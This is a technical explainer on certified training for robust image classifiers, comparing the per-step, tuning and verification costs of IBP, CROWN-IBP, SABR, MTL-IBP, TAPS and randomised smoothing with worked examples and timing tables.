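# When slower certified training is worth its cost in safety-critical applications

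## What certified training is and what its price consists of

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer program can later prove that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which compute a score for each class an input such as an image could belong to and answer with the highest-scoring class. Ordinary training makes a classifier accurate on inputs like those in its training data, but gives no assurance that its answers will stay correct when those inputs change slightly. Certified training is meant to provide that assurance, but it is slower.

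Slower training is easiest to justify in safety-critical applications, where a failure can kill or injure people or do very large damage. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, set the threshold at loss of life or million-dollar damage. Their examples include Tesla's Autopilot, aircraft collision avoidance, nuclear reactor monitoring, and FDA-approved medical devices.

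An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Testing can miss adversarial examples, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues show in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). They took a small network that seemed robust and an image of the digit eight, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then attacked the image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input step by step in the direction that increases the network's error. After 200 steps with ten random restarts, the network still classified the worst image PGD had found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same permitted changes found an image that the network classified as a two.

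Changes like this take little computation to find, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that they rarely occur by chance unless they are large. The value of a proof against them therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone is likely to attack the system.

### Three ways to treat the worst case

Researchers state the property they want to prove for one input at a time. Write f(x) for the scores that a network gives to input x, and y for the correct class. The network is locally robust at x, within a perturbation radius ε, if

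the highest score in f(x + δ) belongs to class y, for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value, so the permitted inputs fill a box centred on x. With ε = 2/255, every pixel value in an image may change by up to two steps on the usual 256-level scale, independently of the others.

Training for this property leads to a problem with one optimisation inside another. If θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the correct class, the aim is to

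minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the loss at the worst point in the box. The outer minimization finds weights that make this loss small on average. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly with a reasonable amount of computation for a network of useful size, and the three kinds of training differ in what they use instead.

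Standard training minimises the loss only at x, not the maximum loss over the box.

At each step, adversarial training runs an attack, usually PGD, and minimises the loss at the altered input the attack finds. This loss is a lower bound on the worst loss in the box, because the altered input is only one point in it. Training can therefore reduce this loss while a worse point remains. For example, a network can withstand PGD on an image of an eight and still classify another image in the box as a two.

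Certified training usually bounds the maximum from above. It computes a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the box, and minimises that. The true value sits between the two substitutes:

loss at the attacked input ≤ true worst loss ≤ computed bound.

Some certified training methods train on a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, while others train on an approximation with no such guarantee. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a library and benchmark for these methods, reports that the approximations work better. SABR, for example, first runs an attack and then bounds the loss over a small box around the point it finds, leaving most of the original box uncovered. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the bounded loss. Training only makes a proof more likely to succeed. The proof itself comes from a separate check on the finished network, so neither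 approximation weakens it.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

The best-performing methods take their bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each value inside the network with a lower and an upper limit. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a network small enough to work on paper:

y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), with x1 and x2 each anywhere in [−1, 1].

ReLU is a common step in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The calculation goes forward through the network in three stages.

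1. The sum x1 + x2 is smallest when both inputs are −1 and largest when both are 1, so it lies in [−2, 2].
2. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends. ReLU(−2) = 0 and ReLU(2) = 2, which gives [0, 2].
3. Subtracting from 2 swaps the ends. The lower limit is 2 − 2 = 0 and the upper limit is 2 − 0 = 2, so y lies in [0, 2].

This proves that y is at least 0 for all of the infinitely many input pairs in the box, without testing each one. If y is the correct class's score minus the score of its only rival, then the rival's score can equal the correct class's score but never exceed it for any input in the box.

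Gowal and colleagues track the centre μ and half-width r of each interval through a full layer of a real network. A layer with weight matrix W and offset b turns the centre into Wμ + b and the half-width into |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. In the toy network, the first layer has weights 1 and 1, and its inputs have centres 0 and half-widths 1, so the new half-width is 1 + 1 = 2, as above.

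The toy answer happens to be exact: y does reach both 0 and 2. A second ReLU is enough to spoil this. Take

y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2).

At most one of the two ReLU terms can be above zero for any input, so y equals 2 minus the absolute value of x1 + x2 and never falls below 0. IBP puts each term in [0, 2] and subtracts both, so its lower limit is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and it cannot prove the property even though it is true. IBP keeps a range for each value but doesn't track which values can occur together, so its box includes a corner where both terms equal 2, which no input can produce. Such errors accumulate across layers, and Mao and colleagues note that they grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

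It may seem odd to train on such a crude bound. Gowal and colleagues turn the limits into a loss by giving the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest, and they mix this worst-case loss with the ordinary one:

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss), with κ between 0 and 1.

They found that a network trained this way adapts until the bound becomes fairly tight. Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, which Mao and colleagues attribute to loss surfaces that are less smooth and harder to optimise. However, the adaptation also limits what the network can learn, because intervals stay narrow only if the weights obey strong constraints.

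### Proofs, and what an accuracy figure counts

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that the network is locally robust within that radius of the input. An incomplete verifier, such as IBP used alone, is fast but may fail to prove robustness even where it holds. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) stress in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that such a failure does not imply that an adversarial example exists.

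Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample. The leading ones work by splitting the problem. For the network with two ReLUs, one split is enough. When x1 + x2 is zero or more, the second ReLU outputs 0, and when it is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0. In both halves y lies in [0, 2], which proves y ≥ 0, the bound that IBP could not prove. A real network can have thousands of ReLUs whose state is uncertain, and each split can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst case. Researchers therefore set a time limit for each input and count the unsettled ones as not certified.

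Three measures of accuracy describe a trained network. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks that testers tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the answer correct everywhere within the radius. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test inputs correctly, attacks fail on 65 of those, and a verifier proves that it is robust on 60. The number of inputs on which the network is robust then lies between 60 and 65. A stronger attack might lower the 65, and a longer verification run might raise the 60.

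Certified accuracy is thus a count over test inputs. Each proof covers the box around one test image, and the next image from a car's camera will normally lie outside all of those boxes. The count can be used to estimate statistically how often a proof would succeed on similar inputs, but it is no guarantee for an input that nobody has checked. Mangal and colleagues separate three things that people call certification: training against a worst-case loss, measuring the proved share of a test set, and checking each input while the system runs. Only the run-time check applies to the specific input the system is handling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard use of this check, in which the system computes a certificate for each arriving input and declines to answer when the certificate fails.

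The correct label is known for a test image but not for a live one, so a certificate at run time can show only that the network's answer would not change for nearby inputs. Brau and colleagues observe that if the network is confidently wrong, it stays confidently wrong throughout the box. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate.

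Le and Cao trained ten networks on each of two image sets, changing only the random seed, and found that certified accuracy varied far more than natural accuracy. On photographs of the surface of Mars, a network that did well on one half of the test inputs was only somewhat more likely to do well on the other half. They used a single small architecture, 100 test inputs and ordinary training, so the result is more relevant to certified accuracy as a measure than to certified training. It is still a reason to distrust a certified accuracy figure from one network and one small test set.

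### The five parts of the price

Certified training takes more time per step, needs longer schedules and tuning, requires verification, lowers natural accuracy, and limits the size and type of network.

A standard training step runs the network forward to compute the loss and backward to work out how to change the weights. IBP also carries a lower and an upper limit through every layer, and methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP run an attack as well. The extra work takes more time and memory, and Cullen and colleagues note that both grow with the size of the model.

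Certified training usually takes more steps, too. Gowal and colleagues found they had to start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly to the target. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) repeats one explanation, that IBP's bounds are loose early in training and make it unstable and hard to tune. The slow increase offsets some of the time IBP saves through its simple arithmetic, and *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) calls the whole procedure time-consuming for this reason. Finding good settings adds more time, because every combination tried means training another network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, show that the length of the increase, the weight on the worst-case loss and the radius used in training all interact, and that earlier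 researchers had often tuned their methods poorly. A team can avoid much of this search by copying published settings, but it risks a worse compromise between accuracy and robustness on its own data.

Verification comes after training and has to be repeated. A certificate holds for one fixed set of weights, so each retrained version needs new proofs, and a check at run time adds work for every input. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size. Certified training reduces this work by producing networks that are easier to verify. Some alternatives move the work elsewhere. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds it to each prediction by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

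Certified training also lowers natural accuracy, and more computing time does not simply restore it. Kaulen and colleagues say that networks from certified training generally perform far worse on unaltered data than conventionally trained ones. Theorists disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states an informal theorem that for some kinds of data, high accuracy depends on combining many weak clues that a robust classifier cannot use. Mangal and colleagues reply that if inputs with different labels lie far enough apart, a network can in principle be accurate, robust and efficiently certifiable. Both claims can hold because they concern different data, but neither helps an engineer whose current methods lose accuracy. In a safety-critical system, that loss is also a safety problem, because misreading an unaltered scan can harm a patient just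 as misreading an altered one can.

Finally, certified training restricts what one can build. Cullen and colleagues judge bound-based methods infeasible for complex architectures and for inputs with very many values, and add that until recently most of them handled little beyond ReLU networks. Mao and colleagues limit their benchmark to changes measured by ‖δ‖∞ because they know of no deterministic method that scales for other measures. A team whose system depends on a large network may have to replace it with a smaller one to get any certificate at all, and the accuracy it loses by switching is a further drawback of certified training.

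## Why a certified training step takes longer

Each step of training a network consists of a forward and a backward pass on one batch of examples. Mao and colleagues write T for the time this step takes in standard training and express the time for every other method as a multiple of T. M is the number of attack steps per batch, including repeats from new starting points, so ten PGD steps from each of three starting points give M = 30.

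### Counting the passes

In adversarial training, each PGD step takes about T, because it requires a forward and backward pass through the network to compute which way to move the pixels. The M steps together take MT, and training on the altered input takes another T, for a total of about (M + 1)T.

IBP sends a box through the network once, without any search. Gowal and colleagues use two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the box's centre and one for its half-width, where an ordinary pass needs one. Working directly with the lower and upper limits would take four. The backward pass doubles in the same way, so the step takes 2T.

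*Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021) puts the same method at 3T. The figures differ because only the larger one includes an ordinary pass on the unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues need that pass because they mix the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss, finishing training with equal weight on each. Mao and colleagues allow for the same mixture, but when they tuned IBP on five benchmark settings, the best weight on the ordinary loss was zero every time. They still run the unaltered images forward, because their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values by averages over the batch, and they take those averages from the unaltered images. Their 2T omits this forward pass. By a count of passes, the original recipe therefore takes 3T and the newer one a little over 2T. On a small network, Gowal and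 colleagues measured a training time 2.3 times that of standard training.

SingleProp, a method from Boopathy and colleagues, removes one of the three passes. It uses each value from the ordinary pass as the centre of that value's interval, so only the half-widths need a separate pass. By the same count that gives 3T for IBP, SingleProp takes 2T.

The shortcut is approximate. Suppose the input to a ReLU is 1 for the unaltered image and can vary by 3 either way, so it lies in [−2, 4]. The output then lies in [0, 4], with centre 2 and half-width 2. One version of SingleProp finds the correct half-width but centres the interval on the unaltered output, which is 1. This gives [−1, 3] and misses everything between 3 and 4, so the resulting loss isn't a true upper bound. Boopathy and colleagues found that the centres and unaltered values were nearly equal in the networks they trained. Even so,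 SingleProp's certified accuracy at the training radius was 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points below IBP's in all five comparisons.

CROWN-IBP spends more computation to get a tighter bound. It runs IBP to find the range of each ReLU's input, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over that range, and then works back from the output to a bound that is linear in the input. The network with two ReLUs from the previous section shows the gain. Writing s for x1 + x2, it is

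y = 2 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), with s anywhere in [−2, 2].

IBP could only prove that y ≥ −2. The straight line joining the two ends of ReLU(s) over this range is s/2 + 1, and it never falls below the ReLU. The matching line for ReLU(−s) is −s/2 + 1. Adding the two lines cancels the s terms and leaves 2, so y ≥ 2 − 2 = 0, which is the exact minimum. This bound is tighter because the lines preserve the dependence of both ReLUs on the same s, which intervals lose.

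Mao and colleagues put the time for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion at 4T, which covers an IBP pass and a backward bounding pass. Loss fusion bounds the loss directly. The original version bounded each class's score separately, so its running time grew with the number of classes, and it could not handle image datasets with many classes.

SABR and MTL-IBP both add an attack to IBP. In SABR, the attack costs MT and the bound over the small box around the attacked point costs 2T, which makes (M + 2)T. The small box has radius λε, and Mao and colleagues used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.8. A small box takes as long to bound as a large one, so λ affects what the network learns but not the price. The weighted average that MTL-IBP minimises is

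(1 − τ) × (loss under attack) + τ × (IBP loss),

with τ between 0.01 and 0.5 in the same experiments. Mao and colleagues list this at (M + 2)T as well. By their own prices for its two parts, (M + 1)T and 2T, it should be (M + 3)T. SABR avoids the extra T because it needs only the attacked point and not the loss there.

TAPS cuts the network in two. IBP carries the box through the first part, and an attack then searches inside the resulting box for the values that do most harm in the second part. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. A proof of robustness has to rule out every rival class, and TAPS matches this by running a separate attack for each class. If t is the standard cost of the first part and K is the number of classes, a batch costs

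2t + K(M + 1)(T − t).

With ten classes, ten attack steps and a second part that accounts for a tenth of the standard time, the formula gives 1.8T + 11T = 12.8T. With a hundred classes, it gives 111.8T. A short second part limits this increase, and Mao and colleagues gave it a single ReLU layer in three of their five settings.

The table works the formulas for a weak attack and a stronger one, in multiples of T.

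| Method | Cost per batch | M = 1 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | T | 1 | 1 |
| IBP | 2T | 2 | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | (M + 1)T | 2 | 11 |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 3 | 12 |
| TAPS with K = 10, t = 0.9T | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 3.8 | 12.8 |

Plain IBP takes as much computation per batch as adversarial training with one attack step, and less than a fifth as much as adversarial training with ten. If IBP includes the ordinary pass, it matches adversarial training with two steps, and Boopathy and colleagues note that adversarial training typically needs far more than two to work well. Certified training is therefore several times slower only for a team that now uses standard training. For such a team, IBP would take two or three times as much computation per batch, and SABR with a ten-step attack would take twelve times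 as much. A team that already trains against a ten-step attack would cut its computation per batch by more than two thirds by moving to IBP, and would add only 9% by moving to SABR.

The attack can also be much weaker than a ten-step one. Mao and colleagues found that in most settings MTL-IBP did best with one step from each of three starting points, which makes M = 3 and the listed time 5T. More steps lowered certified accuracy. A weak attack may be enough partly because of the shape of the loss. In a ReLU network the scores are made of flat pieces that meet wherever a ReLU switches on or off, and a gradient calculated on one piece is a poor guide to the next. Mao and colleagues sampled points around test images of handwritten digits and counted the ReLUs that switched. Networks trained with IBP had about a third as many switching ReLUs as networks trained with a strong form of adversarial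 training. With fewer pieces in the box, a single gradient step is a better guide to the worst point.

### How the price fell

Early certified training took far longer than this. In 2018 Eric Wong and J. Zico Kolter published a method that encloses each ReLU in a convex region and trains on the resulting bound. Boopathy and colleagues reported that methods of this kind take more than 100 times as long as standard training. A later version used random projections to reduce computation, but Gowal and colleagues found that it still took about 80 times as long as standard training on a small network, and they could not get it to run on their largest one.

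IBP cut the time to 3T by accepting a much looser bound. In 2020, CROWN-IBP recovered some tightness but took nine times as long as IBP, which Boopathy and colleagues convert to 27 times standard training. Bounding the classes separately probably accounts for most of that. If one pass of working back takes 2T, as in the version described above, ten classes take 20T. IBP and the ordinary pass bring the total to 23T, which is close to 27T. Later that year, loss fusion removed the factor of ten.

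In 2021, Shi and colleagues also reduced the number of steps that training needs. They rescaled the starting weights so that intervals grow at a steady rate from layer to layer, and added a penalty that controls how many ReLUs are active. Neither change makes an IBP pass much faster. Mao and colleagues use both in every IBP-based method they test.

### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

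Training with straight-line bounds often produces worse networks than training with intervals, even though straight-line bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. According to earlier work that Mao and colleagues cite, this happens because the loss surfaces are rough, discontinuous or overly sensitive to the weights.

All three properties make gradients less useful. A gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in the weights, but a training step makes a larger change. If the loss surface is rough, the slope may be different by the end of the step. If the bound is very sensitive to the weights, the step may change it far more than intended.

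The choice of lines can make a bound discontinuous. Suppose a method places a line below each uncertain ReLU, and picks the line s when the input range extends further above zero than below, and the line 0 otherwise. For a range of [−1, 1.01], it picks s, whose lowest value is −1. If a small change in the weights shifts the range to [−1.01, 1], it picks 0, and the lowest value jumps from −1 to 0. Gradients calculated before the jump don't reflect it. IBP has no such jumps because the ends of its intervals move continuously as the weights change.

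Benchmark results for tighter bounds are mixed. CROWN-IBP takes twice as long per batch as IBP, and in Mao and colleagues' tests it reached higher certified accuracy in three of the five settings and lower in the other two. Gowal and colleagues found one case where the older convex method beat IBP, on small colour photographs with a radius of 2/255, and report that in their experience the convex method does better when the radius is small. A tighter bound may therefore help at a small radius, but it does not reliably improve certified accuracy.

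SABR and MTL-IBP use their extra passes to find a harmful input, which has worked better at small radii. Mao and colleagues offer some evidence on why. They measured how close each trained network's IBP bounds come to the best possible bounds, and at small radii the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest IBP bounds. A method that doesn't force intervals to be narrow leaves the network more freedom in what it can learn. At large radii the pattern was unclear.

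Tighter bounds do help in a different family of methods, which use the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. The usual bound on this constant multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch any input. It has to hold for all inputs, so it is often loose. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead calculate a separate bound around each training example and leave out every ReLU whose output cannot change nearby.

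The usual bound can be much larger than the bound around a particular input, as in one of the paper's toy networks. The network has two layers that multiply three inputs by 3, 2 and 1, each followed by a ReLU with its output capped at 1, and a last layer that adds the three results. The usual bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6. If the input is (1, −1, 0) and can change by up to 0.1, the first value stays above the cap and the second stays below zero, so only the third can vary. Both layers multiply that value by 1, so the bound around this input is 1.

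On the colour photographs, training with the local bound raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 54.3%. Applying the same bound only after training, to a network trained the old way, raised it to just 51.8%, so most of the benefit came from using the tighter bound during training. However, training this way has to estimate the stretch of each layer for every example instead of once for the whole network. These results measure changes by ordinary distance rather than by the largest change to any pixel. They show that the trouble with tighter bounds comes from how a method calculates them, not from their tightness.

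### Randomised smoothing moves the cost

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network layer by layer. It takes a trained network f and builds a second classifier from it, whose answer for an image x is the class that f would choose most often if x received random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. If f picks the leading class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, no change smaller than

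R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the positions are about 2.33 and −2.33, and R is 0.58.

R is the straight-line distance between two images, which combines the changes in all pixel values, so it can't be compared directly with ε. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing each by 2/255 moves the image a distance of 0.43, so a radius of 0.58 covers the whole box for ε = 2/255. It doesn't cover the box for ε = 8/255, which extends to 1.74.

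Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network, so the system has to estimate it for every prediction by running f on noisy copies of the image. To be 99% confident that pA is at least 0.99, the system needs 459 copies that all receive the same answer, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 459 times is just below 0.01. To show with the same confidence that pA is at least 0.999, it needs 4,603 copies. Using about ten times as many copies therefore raises R by about a third, from 0.58 to 0.77. An IBP certificate for one image takes about two forward passes. A camera that has to classify many frames a second may have time for two extra passes per frame but not several hundred.

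There is usually a training cost too, because f has to classify noisy images well. Simply adding noise to the training images costs almost nothing, but researchers have found more expensive recipes that give larger radii. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, compared three of them with standard training on a network of 110 layers:

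- SmoothAdv, which trains against an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier, took 46 times as long.
- MACER, which uses no attack and directly rewards a larger certified radius, took 21 times as long.
- SmoothMix, which trains on blends of images along the direction of an attack to curb overconfident answers, took 5 times as long.

Vaishnavi and colleagues also describe a faster method, which penalises the network when its outputs differ between noisy copies of the same image. With only two copies per image, it produced better certified robustness than SmoothAdv or MACER. Training a smoothed classifier therefore does not require the higher multiples of training time.

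The same paper proposes a way to shorten the training of later networks. It trains one robust network the slow way, then trains each new network to copy that network's outputs on noisy images. This adds a single forward pass per batch, through the older network. Training took about an eighth as long as SmoothMix on average over three network designs, with similar or better certified robustness. When a small robust network had to be trained first, the saving fell to about half. The method suits a manufacturer that replaces its networks regularly, but it does not carry over to the IBP family. A network trained with CROWN-IBP and then smoothed had an average certified radius of only 0.064, compared with more than 0.5 for those trained with SmoothMix, and the network that copied it did no better.

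### What a count of passes leaves out

Total training time is the time per batch multiplied by the number of batches, which varies widely between training schedules. For their main results on the colour photographs, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, an epoch being one pass through all the training images. Boopathy and colleagues did not have the computing resources for this and used 350 epochs, a shorter schedule that Gowal and colleagues also provide. The longer schedule runs about nine times as many images through the network, so it takes about nine times as long if the time per image is the same. Mao and colleagues trained for 160 or 240 epochs on the same images.

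Certified training can also use more memory. The backward pass needs the values the forward pass produced, so a method that carries three sets of values through the network has to store all three. By Boopathy and colleagues' count, IBP needs one and a half times as much memory as SingleProp. A team whose graphics processor runs out of memory can split each batch into parts and add up the gradients from each part. Mao and colleagues found that earlier implementations handled batch normalisation wrongly when they did this, because they computed the averages over each part instead of the whole batch. The correction needs extra forward passes, but these take little time compared with a full training step.

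Storing earlier results can sometimes reduce the computation in a training step. Huang and colleagues use repeated multiplication, starting from a guess, to estimate how much each layer stretches its input. When they stored the last estimate for each training image and started from it the next time, two repetitions gave 54.3% certified accuracy. With a random starting guess, two repetitions gave 0.5% and ten gave 51.6%.

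Hardware also affects how long a pass takes. A graphics processor with spare capacity can compute the centres and half-widths of an interval side by side, or run several attacks from different starting points at once. It can't run the successive steps of one attack in parallel, because each step begins where the last one ended. Two methods with the same count can therefore take different times. SingleProp should be 1.5 times as fast as IBP by count, and Boopathy and colleagues measured it at between 1.5 and 2.2 times as fast. The difference between the counted and measured ratios can be much larger. For the colour photographs at a radius of 8/255, Mao and colleagues used ten attack steps and three restarts, so by their formulas adversarial training takes 31T and IBP takes 2T. The ratio of those counts is more than 15, but the training times they recorded differ by a factor of about six.

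## Measured time for training, tuning and verification

Training one network with a certified method takes hours on a single graphics processor. Finding good settings and verifying the result can each take days or weeks. Mao and colleagues published timings for CNN7, a seven-layer network with more than 10 million weights, which they trained with eight methods on three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes).

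### Training one network

Mao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 using one NVIDIA L4, a modest data-centre processor. They trained every method for 160 epochs in batches of 128 images, raising ε from zero to its target over 80 of those epochs. The table compares their times with the ratios from the previous section's formulas for 24 attack steps per batch, eight from each of three starting points.

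| Method | Training (hours) | Multiple of IBP, measured | Multiple of IBP, by count | Certification (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| SABR | 6.7 | 2.0 | 13 | 44 |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 | 2.3 | 2 | 53 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 7.8 | 2.3 | 12.5 | – |
| MTL-IBP | 10.0 | 3.0 | 13 | 75 |
| TAPS | 30.6 | 9.2 | over 13 | 31 |

The count is about right for CROWN-IBP, which runs no attack, but four to seven times too high for PGD, SABR and MTL-IBP. A processor that runs the three starting points in parallel would take as long as eight steps instead of 24, which would lower the counted ratios to about 5. The rest of the difference may come from work that every method does, such as loading and cropping images, and from batches too small to use the processor fully. This is a guess, because Mao and colleagues do not break their times down.

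For a team that already uses adversarial training, the measured ratios are a better guide than the count. By count, moving from PGD to IBP would save 92% of the training time, but the measured saving was 57%. Moving from PGD to MTL-IBP would add 4% by count, but it added 29%. EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training that resists attacks better, took 36 hours, longer than any of the certified methods.

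At the larger radius of 8/255, Mao and colleagues trained for 240 epochs on an RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer card. IBP took 3.1 hours, MTL-IBP 6.1, TAPS 9.2, SABR 11.4 and PGD 17.8. MTL-IBP was faster than SABR here because it used three attack steps per batch and SABR used thirty. IBP took less time per epoch on the older card than on the L4, so hours from different processors can't be compared directly.

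On TinyImageNet, again with an L4, IBP took 19 hours, PGD 28 and MTL-IBP 42. STAPS, which applies TAPS inside SABR's small box, was the slowest at 92 hours.

Mao and colleagues give no time for standard training, so none of these figures is a training multiple, but they can be used to work out a minimum. IBP runs the unaltered images through the network and also computes bounds, so standard training on the same schedule should take no longer. At 2/255, the training multiple is therefore at least 2 for SABR, 3 for MTL-IBP and 9 for TAPS.

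MTL-IBP took between 2.0 and 3.2 times as long as IBP in all five of Mao and colleagues' settings. Kaulen and colleagues recorded ratios of 2.1 to 2.5 with the same network on a different processor. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) reports a ratio of 2.4 on a smaller network. In an older measurement by Gowal and colleagues, IBP took 2.3 times as long as standard training. If that ratio holds for CNN7, MTL-IBP takes roughly five to seven times as long as standard training. This estimate combines measurements from different networks and training recipes, so one timed run of standard training on CNN7 would give a better estimate.

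### Tuning the settings

A published training time covers one run with settings already chosen. Kaulen and colleagues measured how long it takes to find those settings. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each. Every trial trained a network from scratch with a different combination of settings, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs over which ε rises and the weight on the worst-case loss. The search program used the results of earlier trials to choose each new combination.

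Each search ran on one NVIDIA H100, so hours here are also GPU-hours. The H100 is much faster than the L4. The table gives the tuning time for all 300 trials and the average time to verify one finished network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: tuning | Verifying one network | CIFAR-10, 8/255: tuning | Verifying one network | TinyImageNet, 1/255: tuning | Verifying one network |
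|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 | 21 | 159 | 38 | 758 | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 | 75 | 457 | 25 | 1,568 | 42 |
| SABR | 227 | 145 | 297 | 43 | 1,495 | 127 |
| MTL-IBP | 237 | 132 | 340 | 33 | 1,577 | 104 |

For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the 237 hours averaged 47 minutes per trial. On TinyImageNet, a trial took 5.3 hours, and the whole search would take 66 days on one H100. IBP took about half as long as MTL-IBP or less in every setting. CROWN-IBP took the longest on CIFAR-10 because Kaulen and colleagues ran it there without loss fusion, which gave better results. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP took 2.1 times as long as IBP, close to the counted ratio of 2.

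These totals would be far higher if every trial included complete verification. At 132 hours per network, 300 MTL-IBP networks would take about 40,000 hours, or four and a half years on one H100. Kaulen and colleagues avoided this by ranking the trials with fast incomplete verifiers. They then ran the complete verifier only on the networks with the best combinations of natural and certified accuracy, at most 13 per method.

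Kaulen and colleagues compared the fast ranking with the ranking from complete verification, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For MTL-IBP it was 0.98 at a radius of 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. They could compute this only for the finalists, which were already similar to each other, so agreement across all trials may be better. Still, at the smaller radius, a fast check may discard the network that complete verification would have ranked first.

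Cutting the number of trials per search from 100 to 50 would also halve the tuning time, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the results were usually close. In some cases, however, important improvements appeared only after 75 trials. They advise teams short of computing time to shorten verification before cutting trials.

Mao and colleagues report that their grid search needed up to 250 evaluations. At ten hours each on an L4, 250 MTL-IBP runs would take 2,500 hours, compared with ten hours for a team that copies published settings.

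### Verifying the result

Mao and colleagues first ran two fast checks, IBP and CROWN-IBP. They then ran a complete verifier, MN-BaB, only on the images that neither had certified, for at most 1,000 seconds each. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this took 75 hours, seven and a half times as long as training the network.

The difference is much larger in Kaulen and colleagues' experiments, where verification took 132 hours for a network that trained in about 47 minutes. Part of the reason is the processor. An H100 shortens training, but an image that the verifier never settles takes 1,000 seconds on any machine. The experiments also used different networks and a different verifier, α,β-CROWN. Some of the finalists had settings that favoured natural accuracy, which may make networks harder to verify.

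A small share of the images can take up most of the verification time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verifiers, to which Konstantin Kaulen submitted six networks. Before submitting them, he ran α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the contest, on 10,000 test images for each network. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. Those checks alone took 832 hours.

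At 8/255, about 1.3% of checks timed out. At 2/255, 6.6% timed out for the standard CNN7 and 14.3% for a version with twice as many filters in each convolutional layer. For the wider network, the 1,433 checks that timed out took 398 hours.

Shortening the time limit is therefore the easiest way to save time. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced it from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, total verification time for all the finalists fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They call this a reduction of more than ten times, but their figures give reductions of 6.3 and 7.0 times. A tenfold cut in the limit can reduce total time by at most ten times, and only if every check originally ran for the full 1,000 seconds.

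With the shorter limit, the best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy stayed almost the same, but certified accuracy was somewhat lower because the verifier had less time to finish difficult proofs. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds to give the same trade-offs, and the time fell less, from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR.

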